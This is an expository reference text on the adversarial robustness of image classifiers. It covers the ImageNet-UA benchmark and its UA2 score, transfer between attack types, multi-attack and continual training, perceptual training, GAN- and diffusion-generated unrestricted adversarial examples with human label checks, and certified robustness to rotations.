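A model with accurate gradients can still fail on kinds of distortion it was not trained on. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang et al., 2019) measures this with ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of nineteen attacks that distort photographs, for example by adding snow or warping the image. In one test, a ResNet-50 trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255 kept 38.9% accuracy under PGD with ε = 4/255, but only 0.7% under an attack that lays coloured polygons over the photograph.

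All nineteen attacks follow the classifier's gradient, as PGD does. They differ from a standard attack in the changes they allow.

### Gradient search over snow, warps and JPEG coefficients

Each attack is a differentiable function A that takes an image x and a list of settings δ and returns a distorted image. The attacker looks for the settings that solve

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, A(x,\delta), y)$$

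The budget ε limits the settings, not the pixel changes, so a small δ can move an image far outside the usual ball. To search, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss at the distorted image x′ = A(x, δ) and uses the chain rule to convert it into a gradient for the settings:

$$\nabla_\delta L = \left(\frac{\partial A}{\partial \delta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{x'} L$$

The rest of the search is ordinary PGD, with δ in place of the pixels.

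The snow attack starts with an array in which most entries are zero. A filter spreads each non-zero entry into a snowflake, and the attack adds the flakes to the photograph. The attack adjusts only the non-zero entries, which set each flake's brightness.

The elastic attack gives every pixel position (i, j) a displacement V(i, j) and fills that position with the colour at (i, j) + V(i, j) in the original, blending neighbouring pixels where necessary. For a 224 × 224-pixel photograph, V consists of about 100,000 numbers. A Gaussian filter smooths V so that neighbouring pixels move together and the picture looks bent rather than scrambled. Kaufmann and colleagues adapted this attack from StAdv (Xiao and colleagues, 2018), but their other eighteen attacks are new.

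JPEG stores each small patch of an image as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the coefficient of each pattern. The JPEG attack changes every coefficient by up to a fixed amount and converts the result back into pixels, using a differentiable version of the JPEG procedure.

Gradient search works much better here than it did for rotations and shifts. Kaufmann and colleagues compared it with a random grid search that tried 1,000 settings per image. Average accuracy was 74.1% under the random search and 7.2% under the gradient search. The explanation by Engstrom and colleagues would predict this result, since most of these distortions have far more than three parameters.

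### Distortion levels and the UA2 score

Each attack has a low, a medium and a high budget. The numbers are not comparable between attacks because they measure different things. For instance, the medium budget is 3/255 per coefficient for JPEG and a Euclidean length of 15 for snow.

To check that the medium distortion level leaves the true label intact, Kaufmann and colleagues showed each image to four raters, who picked a label from a list or marked the image as too corrupted. The majority answer was correct for 95.4% of unaltered images and about 91% of distorted ones. The glitch attack, which greys the picture and shifts its colour channels in horizontal bars, was an exception. Raters labelled only 80.2% of those images correctly, and 16% were classed as corrupted or ambiguous. Some of a classifier's errors under this attack may therefore be on images that people can't identify either.

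The summary score, UA2 (for "unforeseen adversarial accuracy"), is the average accuracy over a set 𝐀 of eight core attacks at the medium level:

$$\mathrm{UA2} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{A \in \mathbf{A}} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_A, f)$$

The eight core attacks are snow, elastic, JPEG, glitch, kaleidoscope (coloured polygons), wood (rings like wood grain), Gabor (patterned noise) and pixel (coarse blocks). The benchmark's rules forbid training on these, but developers may use the other eleven attacks to tune a defence.

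UA2 is an average, so it can hide a complete failure on one attack. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a modern convolutional network, has a UA2 of 19.2% although its accuracy under the JPEG attack is zero. UA2 also doesn't adjust for how hard each attack is to resist. The benchmark's first version used a score called UAR, which, according to OpenAI, compares a model against a strong defence that knows the type of distortion in advance.

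### Scores on ImageNet-UA

The table gives ImageNet accuracy for some of the models that Kaufmann and colleagues tested. The PGD column uses an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

| Model | Unaltered | PGD | UA2 | JPEG | Elastic | Snow | Kaleidoscope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, large | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.3% | 42.6% | 14.2% | 46.2% |
| ViT-base, ℓ∞ training (4/255) | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 52.6% | 26.3% | 27.1% | 8.1% |
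| ConvNeXt-base, ℓ∞ training (4/255) | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% | 39.0% | 23.8% | 30.2% | 2.5% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% | 39.1% | 4.0% | 16.1% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 training (5) | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 39.7% | 11.9% | 15.4% | 0.3% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ training (8/255) | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 6.9% | 11.8% | 15.6% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

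Accuracy under PGD is a poor guide to UA2. ConvNeXt-V2-large has no measured robustness to PGD, but its UA2 is nearly twice that of the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50. Part of its advantage probably comes from how it was trained. Unlike an older ConvNeXt of the same size (198 million parameters), it was pretrained on unlabelled images and has a new normalisation layer. Its UA2 in that comparison is 19.1%, against 10.6% for the older model. Larger models also scored higher, but with diminishing gains.

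DINOv2's first place is doubtful. Its accuracy under PGD falls only from 16.7% at a budget of 2/255 to 14.4% at 8/255, which is a sign of gradient masking. When Kaufmann and colleagues ran the two Auto-PGD attacks from AutoAttack, DINOv2's accuracy fell to 0.0% even at 2/255. The same attacks lowered the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50's accuracy only from 38.9% to 33.8% at 4/255. The ImageNet-UA attacks also use plain PGD steps, so they may overstate DINOv2's robustness. If they do, the adversarially trained transformer may be the most robust model in the table.

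The case for ℓ2 training is also weaker than it looks. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend it as a baseline because the ℓ2-trained ResNet-50 averaged 13.9% over eight attacks and the ℓ∞-trained one 10.0%. The whole difference comes from the JPEG attack. Over the other seven, the averages are 10.2% and 10.4%. The low JPEG score may be peculiar to that ℓ∞-trained network, since the two other ℓ∞-trained models in the table scored 39.0% and 52.6% on the same attack. ℓ2 training again did better on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with 25.0% against 17.5%, but on CIFAR-10 the order depended on the budgets and the training data.

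### Transfer from one attack to another

In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025), Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues show more fully which kinds of robustness occur together. They trained CIFAR-10 networks on one attack each and tested every network on twelve: the eight core attacks plus ℓ2, ℓ∞, StAdv and ReColor. StAdv displaces pixels, and ReColor transforms the image's colour space, so that all pixels of one colour change together. The budgets were 0.5 for ℓ2, 8/255 for ℓ∞, 0.05 for StAdv and 0.06 for ReColor, where StAdv and ReColor each have their own scale. The eight core attacks were run at the medium level. The table shows seven of the networks.

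| Trained on | Unaltered | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | StAdv | ReColor | JPEG | Elastic | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 91.1% | 70.0% | 29.4% | 0.8% | 33.7% | 64.2% | 45.1% | 24.6% |
| ℓ∞ | 85.5% | 59.4% | 51.0% | 6.3% | 56.3% | 54.0% | 51.0% | 36.8% |
| StAdv | 87.1% | 5.5% | 0.1% | 56.2% | 5.7% | 11.1% | 76.0% | 57.8% |
| ReColor | 93.6% | 37.2% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 67.5% | 45.4% | 35.6% | 37.1% |
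| JPEG | 90.3% | 56.5% | 21.5% | 0.5% | 34.7% | 73.5% | 40.0% | 21.1% |
| Elastic | 94.1% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 7.5% | 7.9% | 11.2% | 79.5% | 53.7% |
| Snow | 95.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.6% | 0.9% | 15.2% | 92.0% |

Training a network against pixel changes gives it almost no robustness to displacement, and vice versa. The ℓ2-trained network keeps 70.0% accuracy under ℓ2 attack but 0.8% under StAdv, and the StAdv-trained network keeps 56.2% under StAdv but 0.1% under ℓ∞. A leaderboard of ℓp robustness would rank the ℓ2-trained network well and the StAdv-trained network near the bottom, though each fails almost completely against an attack it was not trained on.

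ℓ2 and JPEG are the closest pair of attacks in the table. A likely reason is that JPEG's conversion into wave patterns, apart from rounding and rescaling, preserves the Euclidean length of a change but not its largest pixel value. A bounded change to the coefficients is then also a bounded change in ℓ2. This would explain why the JPEG-trained network does much better under ℓ2 than under ℓ∞.

Robustness can also transfer in only one direction. A network trained on StAdv scores 76.0% under the elastic attack, nearly as much as one trained on the elastic attack, but the elastic-trained network scores only 7.5% under StAdv. This may be because the elastic attack uses a smoothing filter, so a network trained on it is not trained on rougher warps.

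Averages over these attacks again look better than the worst case. Dai and colleagues therefore also report union accuracy, which counts an image as correct only if the network withstands every attack on it:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{A}\ \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i^{A}) = y_i\big]$$

Here xᵢᴬ is the version of image i that attack A produces, and the term in the sum is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 otherwise. Union accuracy can't exceed the lowest accuracy under any single attack, and it is lower still when different attacks fool the network on different images. The ℓ∞-trained network averages 48.7% over the twelve attacks, its lowest accuracy under a single attack is 6.3%, and its union accuracy is 1.3%. None of the other eleven networks has a union accuracy above 0.1%.

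Even union accuracy may overstate robustness, because it is measured by applying the attacks one at a time. A classifier could label a photograph correctly after a warp or a colour shift but not after both, much as rotations and PGD together reduced accuracy more than either did alone.

### How robustness to one change can reduce robustness to another

More adversarial training can make a network less robust to an attack it has not seen. OpenAI reports that training against ℓ∞ attacks with growing budgets at first improved robustness to both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks. Beyond some point, robustness to ℓ1 fell while robustness to ℓ∞ stayed about the same. (The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, so it allows large changes to a few pixels.)

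Some conflicts of this kind are unavoidable, as Tramèr and Boneh argued in the 2019 paper that also described the MNIST cutoff filters. A simplified example shows why. Each input has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature equal to the label, and 10,000 weak features, each equal to 0.02 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sum of the weak features has a mean of 200 times the label and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label about 98% of the time.

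An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.04 can subtract 0.04 times the label from every weak feature, making them point to the wrong label, but can hardly change the strong feature. An ℓ1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can reverse the strong feature but shift the sum of the weak ones by at most 2. A classifier that uses only the strong feature therefore resists the ℓ∞ attack, and one that uses only the weak features resists the ℓ1 attack.

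No classifier can resist both. Consider inputs whose strong feature is +1 and whose weak features are centred on −0.02. They could be examples of +1 after the ℓ∞ attack or examples of −1 after the ℓ1 attack, and the two groups have exactly the same distribution. Any rule that gets more of one group right gets more of the other wrong, so

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\ell_\infty} + \mathrm{Acc}_{\ell_1} \le 100\%$$

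The example shows that the data can cause a trade-off whatever the network or training method, but not how severe the trade-off is for photographs, where the features that resist different attacks may overlap more.

Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy on distortions that nobody has optimised. Kaufmann and colleagues ran their core attacks with random settings and no gradient search. The ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 55.2% and the ℓ2-trained one 43.2%, the reverse of their order on UA2. The ordinary network also did better on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of common corruptions such as noise, blur and bad weather, with an error score of 76.7 against 89.0 for the ℓ2-trained one. A developer's choice between the two networks would therefore depend on whether they expect natural distortions or ones optimised by an attacker.

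The ℓ2-trained network's clean accuracy is twenty points lower, which accounts for much of its deficit on random distortions. Data augmentation had the opposite effect. A ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, which mixes several altered copies of each image, scored 59.1% on the random distortions but only 3.5% on UA2.

### Training on several attacks

The direct remedy is to train on every attack the developer knows about. Tramèr and Boneh proposed either averaging the loss over all the attacks or using only the attack that produces the highest loss on each image. Both methods run every attack on every training image, so the computation grows with the number of attacks.

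Retraining a network from scratch each time someone invents an attack would take a lot of computation. Dai and colleagues studied continual robust training, in which a developer trains a network on one attack and then briefly retrains it as each new one appears. In their main test, they introduced the attacks in the order ℓ2, StAdv, ℓ∞, ReColor. The first stage took 100 passes through the training data, and each later stage took 10.

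Retraining on only the newest attack made the network lose robustness to earlier ones. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under StAdv fell from 54.5% just after training on StAdv to 11.2% after the ℓ∞ stage and 3.9% after the ReColor stage. Continuing to train on the old attacks largely prevents this. A method by Croce and Hein keeps computation low by using one attack per batch, and picks an attack more often when the network does badly against it.

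Dai and colleagues also added a penalty to the training loss. If z(x) is the list of logits for image x and C(x) is the set of images that the current attack may produce from it, the penalty is proportional to

$$\max_{x' \in C(x)} \lVert z(x') - z(x) \rVert_2$$

They derived this from a bound on the gap between a network's losses under two attacks. The gap is at most a constant times the sum of the largest logit changes that the two attacks can cause, averaged over the sampled images, plus a term for sampling error. If neither attack can change the logits much, the network can't do much worse under one than under the other. During the first stage, however, the developer can limit the logit changes only for the known attack, so the bound gives no guarantee against an unknown one.

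The penalty nevertheless helped on CIFAR-10. Adding it to ordinary ℓ2 training raised accuracy from 2.1% to 48.2% under StAdv and from 44.9% to 65.5% under ReColor, although the network had trained on neither attack. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by less than two points. The gain depended on the penalty's weight. In another set of runs, half the weight raised accuracy under StAdv from 0.8% to only 17.4%. In the main results, Dai and colleagues used the full AutoAttack only for the ℓp attacks and tested StAdv and ReColor with 20 steps of gradient search. Given how far plain PGD overstated DINOv2's robustness, the StAdv figures should be checked with a stronger attack.

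The next table shows union accuracy over the four attacks for networks trained on all of them. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once, worst attack per image | 37.4% | 18.7% | 55.3% |
| All at once, average loss | 30.4% | 14.1% | 47.9% |
| In sequence, newest attack only | 2.5% | 1.4% | 22.6% |
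| In sequence, one sampled attack per batch | 29.4% | 10.6% | 36.3% |
| In sequence, sampled attack with penalty | 34.9% | 8.1% | 42.6% |
| In sequence, worst attack per image | 36.0% | 14.6% | 41.4% |

Training on all four attacks at once and using the worst one for each image gave the highest union accuracy on every dataset. On CIFAR-10, sequential training with the penalty came within three points of that accuracy and took about 27 hours instead of more than 50. Each new attack added only about three hours. But in the paper's main results, sequential training on the worst attack per image, without the penalty, also took about 27 hours and had slightly higher union accuracy. The version with the penalty had higher average accuracy, at 58.9% against 57.7%. On CIFAR-100, adding the penalty lowered union accuracy.

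The order of the attacks also matters. When Dai and colleagues began with ℓ∞ on ImageNette and ended with ℓ2, the sampled method with the penalty reached 52.0% instead of 42.6%. Developers can choose which known attack to start with, even though they don't control the order in which others discover attacks.

The best CIFAR-10 network in the table was trained on all four attacks, but nearly two thirds of the test images were still misclassified under at least one of them. Its accuracy was lowest under ℓ∞, at 41.7%, compared with 52.3% under StAdv and 65.1% under ReColor.

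### Perceptual distances and other broad defences

A developer can also try to cover unknown attacks by training on a broader set of changes. Perceptual adversarial training, which Laidlaw and colleagues proposed, allows any change that keeps an image similar by an estimate of human judgement. The estimate comes from the hidden states of an image classifier. If φ(x) is a suitably scaled list of those states, the attacker may use any image x′ for which

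$$\lVert \phi(x') - \phi(x) \rVert_2 \le \varepsilon$$

A slight warp may change many pixels greatly but leave the hidden states nearly the same, so this set can include warps, colour shifts and faint noise. The method depends on how well φ matches human judgement, but φ comes from a classifier that may have blind spots of its own. If the set includes edits that alter the true class, training on them teaches the network to ignore real differences.

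Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method with ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes:

| Training | Unaltered | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.7% | 3.2% |
| ℓ∞ | 79.7% | 17.5% |
| ℓ2 | 71.6% | 25.0% |
| Perceptual | 75.0% | 26.2% |
| Perceptual with variation penalty | 69.4% | 29.5% |

Perceptual training raised UA2 by only 1.2 points over ℓ2 training, though its accuracy on unaltered images was also 3.4 points higher. The variation penalty resembles the one Dai and colleagues used, but it limits how far apart the network's outputs can be for any two allowed versions of an image. Adding it raised UA2 by another 3.3 points and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 5.6 points. These scores are averages, so they don't show which distortions still cause errors.

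Two other methods made larger differences on CIFAR-10, where Kaufmann and colleagues built a similar benchmark. The Meta Noise Generator, which learns what changes to train on to protect against several ℓp balls at once, reached a UA2 of 51.1%, compared with 39.8% for ℓ∞ training, and was also more accurate on unaltered images. In a separate comparison, adding PixMix, a data augmentation method, to ℓ∞ training at 4/255 raised UA2 from 37.3% to 45.1% and ordinary accuracy from 89.3% to 91.4%. PixMix alone reached a UA2 of only 15.0%, though with a smaller network. Kaufmann and colleagues left testing the noise generator on the full ImageNet benchmark to future work.

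Another method needs less computation. It adds strong random noise to each training image and penalises the resulting change in the logits. When Dai and colleagues combined it with ℓ∞ training on CIFAR-10, accuracy under StAdv rose from 6.3% to 42.3% and union accuracy over all twelve attacks rose from 1.3% to 8.4%. Accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack fell from 51.0% to 40.6%, and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 85.5% to 78.0%. The network's lowest accuracy under any single attack was 26.6%, against the pixel attack. Union accuracy was much lower, so different attacks must have fooled the network on different images. Using the same noise penalty when retraining on a new attack usually lowered union accuracy, so it is useful only in the first stage of training.

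## Images made by generative models

Most of the attacks described so far alter an existing image. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Shu and colleagues (2018) instead generated entire images with a generative model, a network that learns to produce new images resembling its training data. They searched its outputs for images that people would assign to one class and the classifier would assign to another. One of the MNIST networks they attacked had certificates for 94.2% of the test digits. Every image they collected fooled that network, and human judges gave 88.8% of them the intended label.

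They named such inputs unrestricted adversarial examples. This reference calls them adversarial examples, although many papers use that term only for test images with small changes.

### Searching a generator's latent space

The generator g turns a list of random numbers z, called a latent code, and a class y into an image g(z, y). It is trained against a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. An auxiliary classifier c learns to predict the class of both kinds of image, which helps train the generator to produce images of class y. After training, the attacker leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts only z.

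Suppose the attacker wants an image that people read as class y and the attacked classifier f as class t. The attacker draws a random code z⁰ with m entries and looks for the code z that minimises

$$-\log p_f\big(t \mid g(z,y)\big) + \frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\big(|z_i - z_i^0| - \varepsilon,\ 0\big) - \lambda_2 \log p_c\big(y \mid g(z,y)\big)$$

Here p_f and p_c are the probabilities that the attacked classifier f and the auxiliary classifier assign, and λ₁ and λ₂ are fixed weights. The first term falls as f assigns more probability to the wrong class t.

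The second term is zero while every entry of z stays within ε of its starting value, and it grows as entries move further away. Without this term, every search for a given class might end at the same image. The term limits only the latent code, and the pixels can change freely.

The third term penalises images that the auxiliary classifier c does not assign to y. It helps only if c and f make different mistakes, which Song and colleagues assume. Even when c assigns an image to y, the image may not look realistic to a person, as *AT-GAN* (2019) points out, so people have to check the results.

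A second version of the attack combines the latent search with an ordinary attack by adding a small amount of noise to the generated image, up to 0.3 per pixel on MNIST, and adjusting the noise together with z.

Song and colleagues explain the attack's success with the linearity argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, applied to the entries of z instead of pixels.

### Results on certified and adversarially trained networks

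Five workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site labelled each image, with an option for images that belonged to no class, and the majority answer counted as the true label. On real MNIST digits, the majority was right 99.6% of the time. Song and colleagues chose MNIST, house numbers (SVHN) and celebrity faces labelled male or female (CelebA) because their labels are less ambiguous than those of CIFAR-10.

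| Attacked network | Success of attacks inside the ball | Generated images accepted by judges | Accepted, with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, certified (Raghunathan and colleagues) | at most 35.0% | 86.6% | not reported |
| MNIST, certified (Wong and Kolter) | at most 5.8% | 88.8% | not reported |
| MNIST, adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SVHN, adversarial training | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
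| CelebA, adversarial training | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The second column gives the percentage of existing images that an attack can make the network misclassify. The last two columns give the percentage of generated images that already fool the network and that judges assign to the intended class. These last percentages are not error rates, because they don't show how often the network would misclassify a random image from the generator.

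The certificates remain valid, since each covers only changes of up to 0.1 per pixel to one test digit. The stroke edges of two handwritten 5s usually fall in different places, so some pixels differ by nearly 1. A new digit therefore almost always lies outside the certified balls around the test digits, whether a person or a generator drew it.

A developer could compute a new certificate around the generated image, but it would prove only that nearby images get the same label. If the network classifies a generated 5 as a 3, the certificate would prove that it also classifies the neighbouring images as 3s.

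PGD can also fool these certified networks if it is given a larger pixel budget, but its changes are easier to see. Song and colleagues raised the budget to 0.31 for one network and 0.2 for the other, and PGD succeeded 86.0% and 83.5% of the time. They then paired each altered digit with a real one and asked people which was artificial. People usually answered correctly, but they did so more often for PGD (92.9% and 87.6%) than for the generator (76.8% and 78.2%).

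Most of the failures were specific to the attacked network. Song and colleagues tested other networks on the accepted images that had fooled Mądry and colleagues' network. A network of the same design without adversarial training classified 95.1% correctly, and an adversarially trained network of a different design, 93.7%. The certified networks did worse, at 77.1% and 84.3%. So most of the digits were not inherently confusing, and networks with similar test accuracy can have quite different decision boundaries away from the test images. Song and colleagues attribute the failures to a shift away from the training distribution, much as Zhang and colleagues did for rescaled digits.

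### Steering a diffusion model

Most recent attacks of this kind use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step until an image appears. A text prompt or class label guides the process. The attacker can intervene at many of these steps, whereas the earlier generator produces an image in a single pass.

Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, intervene at every step. The diffusion model first produces a slightly cleaner image x̄ guided by the true class y. The attack then moves it towards the wrong class t:

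$$\tilde x = \bar x + s\,\sigma^2\, \nabla_{\bar x} \log p_f(t \mid \bar x)$$

Here σ is the noise level of the step and s sets the strength of the attack. The next denoising step tends to remove changes that look unnatural, and the attack then alters the image again. After each complete image, the attack also adjusts the initial noise and starts over.

Nothing in this procedure requires an existing photograph, but the attacker can supply one. In that case, a saliency map m marks the regions that matter most for recognising the object, with values from 0 to 1. The attack adds the appropriate amount of noise to the photograph, giving x_ref, and blends it in:

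$$x_{\text{next}} = (1-m)\odot \tilde x + m \odot x_{\text{ref}}$$

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The salient regions therefore stay close to the photograph, while the rest can change. On an ordinary ResNet-50, the attack produced the chosen wrong label 97.6% of the time. The same images fooled nine other networks 51.2% of the time on average.

When an attacker steers a diffusion model with a classifier's raw gradient, the image can become less probable under the diffusion model. *DPAC* (2025) removes the part of the gradient that changes this probability and shows that the attacker then needs less steering for the same effect on the classifier.

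Another drawback of raw gradients is that images made with and without them often look almost the same, as Collins, French and colleagues (2025) found in *NatADiff*. In those cases, the classifier's gradient has only added a small perturbation to a generated image, much as PGD would. An attack that sets no limit on pixel changes may therefore still find the same kind of adversarial example as a standard attack, but from a new starting image.

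Collins and colleagues wanted errors more like those on real photographs, where a classifier relies on a misleading cue, such as expecting sharks only in water. They steer Stable Diffusion with two prompts, one naming the true class and one naming both the true and the wrong class. At each step, the attack uses the noise estimate

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon + (1-\mu)\,\omega\, v_{\text{true}} + \mu\,\rho\, v_{\text{both}} - s\beta\, g$$

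The diffusion model's estimate without a prompt is ε, and v_true and v_both are the changes the two prompts make to it. The weights ω and ρ set the strength of the prompts, while μ shifts the balance towards the prompt with both classes. The vector g is the direction of the attacked classifier's gradient, s sets its strength, and β depends on the noise level. To suppress small perturbations, the attack computes g from the classifier's average output over several transformed copies of the image.

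Collins and colleagues made images to fool an ordinary ResNet-50, then tested them on two older adversarially trained networks. The table shows the share of images each network misclassified. "Classifier guidance" uses the raw gradient, while DiffAttack and ACA use diffusion models to alter existing photographs.

| Images | ResNet-50 (attacked directly) | Adversarially trained ResNet | Adversarially trained Inception |
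|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 5.3% | 3.0% | 5.8% |
| PGD | 99.4% | 4.9% | 8.1% |
| DiffAttack | 92.5% | 35.3% | 43.3% |
| ACA | 78.8% | 49.8% | 53.1% |
| Classifier guidance, random wrong class | 99.6% | 31.4% | 33.5% |
| Classifier guidance, similar wrong class | 99.9% | 38.7% | 41.1% |
| NatADiff, random wrong class | 96.9% | 55.3% | 58.9% |
| NatADiff, similar wrong class | 99.3% | 65.3% | 66.8% |

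PGD images had little effect on the adversarially trained networks, but NatADiff images fooled them more than half the time. Gradient masking can't explain this result, since the attack never used these networks' gradients. But comparing with unaltered photographs exaggerates the attack's effect. Images made by classifier guidance with a random wrong class fooled each of the eight networks not attacked directly 26% to 35% of the time. The figures were similar when the attack targeted Inception or a large vision transformer instead. The networks were probably fooled this often because they would misclassify many Stable Diffusion images without any attack, so plain generated images would be a fairer baseline. NatADiff still fooled the adversarially trained networks 24 to 27 percentage points more often than classifier guidance did.

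Collins and colleagues also tested DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an input and uses a diffusion model to remove it. It lowered PGD's success rate on ResNet-50 from 99.4% to 21.9%, but NatADiff's only from 99.3% to 71.3%. We would expect this if DiffPure removes small perturbations but leaves larger image features in place.

### Attacks that query the defended network

In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) attack a network using its output probabilities instead of its gradients. They start from a photograph and compute a noisy version that a diffusion model can turn back into nearly the same picture. After each denoising step, they try small changes to the latent code and use the network's outputs to find those that favour the strongest wrong class. They adapted six existing query-based attacks for this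 search, including Square Attack. They do not limit how far the final pixels may differ from the original photograph.

With 720 queries per image, the attack reduced the average accuracy of eleven networks to 12.1%, compared with 17.7% for the best attack that relied on images built against other networks. This comparison favours the new attack because the older one made no queries to the network under test. Chen and colleagues report that their strongest versions also beat these older attacks on four adversarially trained networks, lowering accuracy further and producing images of better quality as measured by FID.

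They also tried two ways of changing the prompt. The first, adding guidance towards the strongest wrong class, lowered average accuracy by a further 4.1 to 15.3 points, depending on the attack, but could introduce visible features of that class. The second, searching for a slightly altered version of the original prompt's numerical representation, lowered accuracy by 5.9 to 24.6 points and raised FID by at most 0.7 when the latent search used 60 queries per step.

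An attacker needs even less information with HopSkipJump, which uses only predicted labels. *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (2022) applies it to a generator's latent code. When Chen and colleagues adapted this method to their diffusion model, it did worse against ResNet-50 than their own attack, even with ten times as many queries.

The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) reports even higher success rates, including nearly 100% against leading RobustBench models for a diffusion attack that protects the salient regions of the image. But such a figure counts as an error rate only if people still see the intended class in the images.

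### Does the image still show its intended class?

The main objection to these attacks is that the mistake may be the generator's, not the classifier's. If the generator draws a 7 when given the label 1, a classifier that labels the image 7 is right. Song and colleagues argue, under strong assumptions, that the classifier is more likely to be wrong when the two disagree. But even rare generator errors can matter, because the search keeps only disagreements. Suppose a generator draws the wrong digit 1% of the time and a classifier misreads 1% of the correctly drawn digits. About half of their disagreements would then be generator errors.

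The judges' answers show that this happens more often for some classes than others. All the images collected against the two certified networks counted as successes before the label check, but 86.6% and 88.8% did afterwards. The rates were 48.3% and 57.3% for images meant to be 1s, and above 80% for every other digit.

In NatADiff, raising the setting μ from 0 to 0.5 with randomly chosen wrong classes increased the average success rate over nine networks from 52.1% to 69.5%. But at high values of μ, some images showed both the true class and the wrong one, and others showed only the wrong one. High success on many networks could therefore mean that they share a weakness, or that they all correctly recognise an object that the image was not supposed to contain.

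Collins and colleagues used μ = 0.2 in their main tests and checked the labels with 22 people, who each saw 60 images. Participants reported the true class in 91% of cases, the wrong class in 7% and neither in 2%. Even if the remaining 9% of images had all fooled the adversarially trained ResNet, removing them would lower NatADiff's success with similar wrong classes from 65.3% to about 62%, so unclear labels at that rate can't explain most of the result.

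The true rate may be higher, because the study used only 148 easily recognised classes out of ImageNet's 1,000. Attacks towards a similar class often turn one dog breed into another, which untrained people can't judge reliably. The three answer choices also did not include "both", so an image containing both objects could count as showing the true class.

Other studies instead measure whether an image looks altered. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke et al., 2025) ran six attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and collected ratings from 346 people on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The table shows the three diffusion-based attacks and NCF, which recolours parts of a photograph. The last column is a Fréchet distance, which compares image features as FID does and should be low for realistic images.

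| Attack | Success on the network | Mean rating, altered images | Mean rating, real images | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 696 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 793 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1,865 |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 147 |

People could tell the altered images from real ones for all six attacks, despite earlier claims that such changes were imperceptible. These ratings don't show that the classifier's errors were invalid, because a dog that has obviously been recoloured is still a dog. ACA's successes are more doubtful, since its outputs only vaguely resembled the original photographs and often showed the main object in an abstract form. The raters judged only whether an image looked modified, so it is unclear how many of ACA's successful images still matched their original labels.

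The Fréchet distance was lowest for NCF, which people found the least convincing of the six attacks, and highest for AdvPP, which they found the most convincing. The better FID that Chen and colleagues report is therefore weak evidence that their images look more natural to people, and it doesn't show that the images keep their class.

### Training on generated failures

Adversarial training can use generated images in the same way as PGD examples. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) reports that such training quickly stops the attack by Song and colleagues. Their generator never changes, so the attack finds few misclassified images once the classifier has learned to label the ones the generator can produce.

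The protection did not extend to an attacker who adapts. The 2019 paper's attack keeps training the generator against the classifier, so the generator can learn to produce new kinds of failure. The attack succeeded about 80% of the time in the paper's main tests, and adversarial training did not stop it. A developer who tests a retrained classifier only with the generator used in training would therefore overestimate its robustness. The paper did not fully test transfer, which would require training a classifier on failures from one generator and attacking it with an independently built one.

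Generated images may also have the wrong labels. If a developer trained on the digits that fooled Wong and Kolter's network and kept the intended labels, about one in nine labels would be wrong according to the human judges. To discard those images first, people would have to check every new batch.

The effect on accuracy on clean images seems to depend on how the generated images are made. *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (2021) found that training on generated examples from earlier work reduced this accuracy. Adversarial training with the paper's own method, which changes a generator's latent variables directly, improved results on clean images in two related tasks, locating objects and labelling each part of an image.

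## Proofs of robustness to rotation, colour change and blur

The 775-point grid attack described earlier leaves gaps between the rotations it tests, and a finer grid would still leave some. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) points out that even with a million angles between 0° and 90°, a classifier that is right at 30° and at 30.00009° could still be wrong at an angle in between. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) provides certificates that cover whole ranges of rotations and other changes to ImageNet photographs. One of its classifiers is proven to label 30.4% of test images correctly at every rotation of up to 30° either way, and another to label 70.0% correctly at every brightness change of up to 40%.

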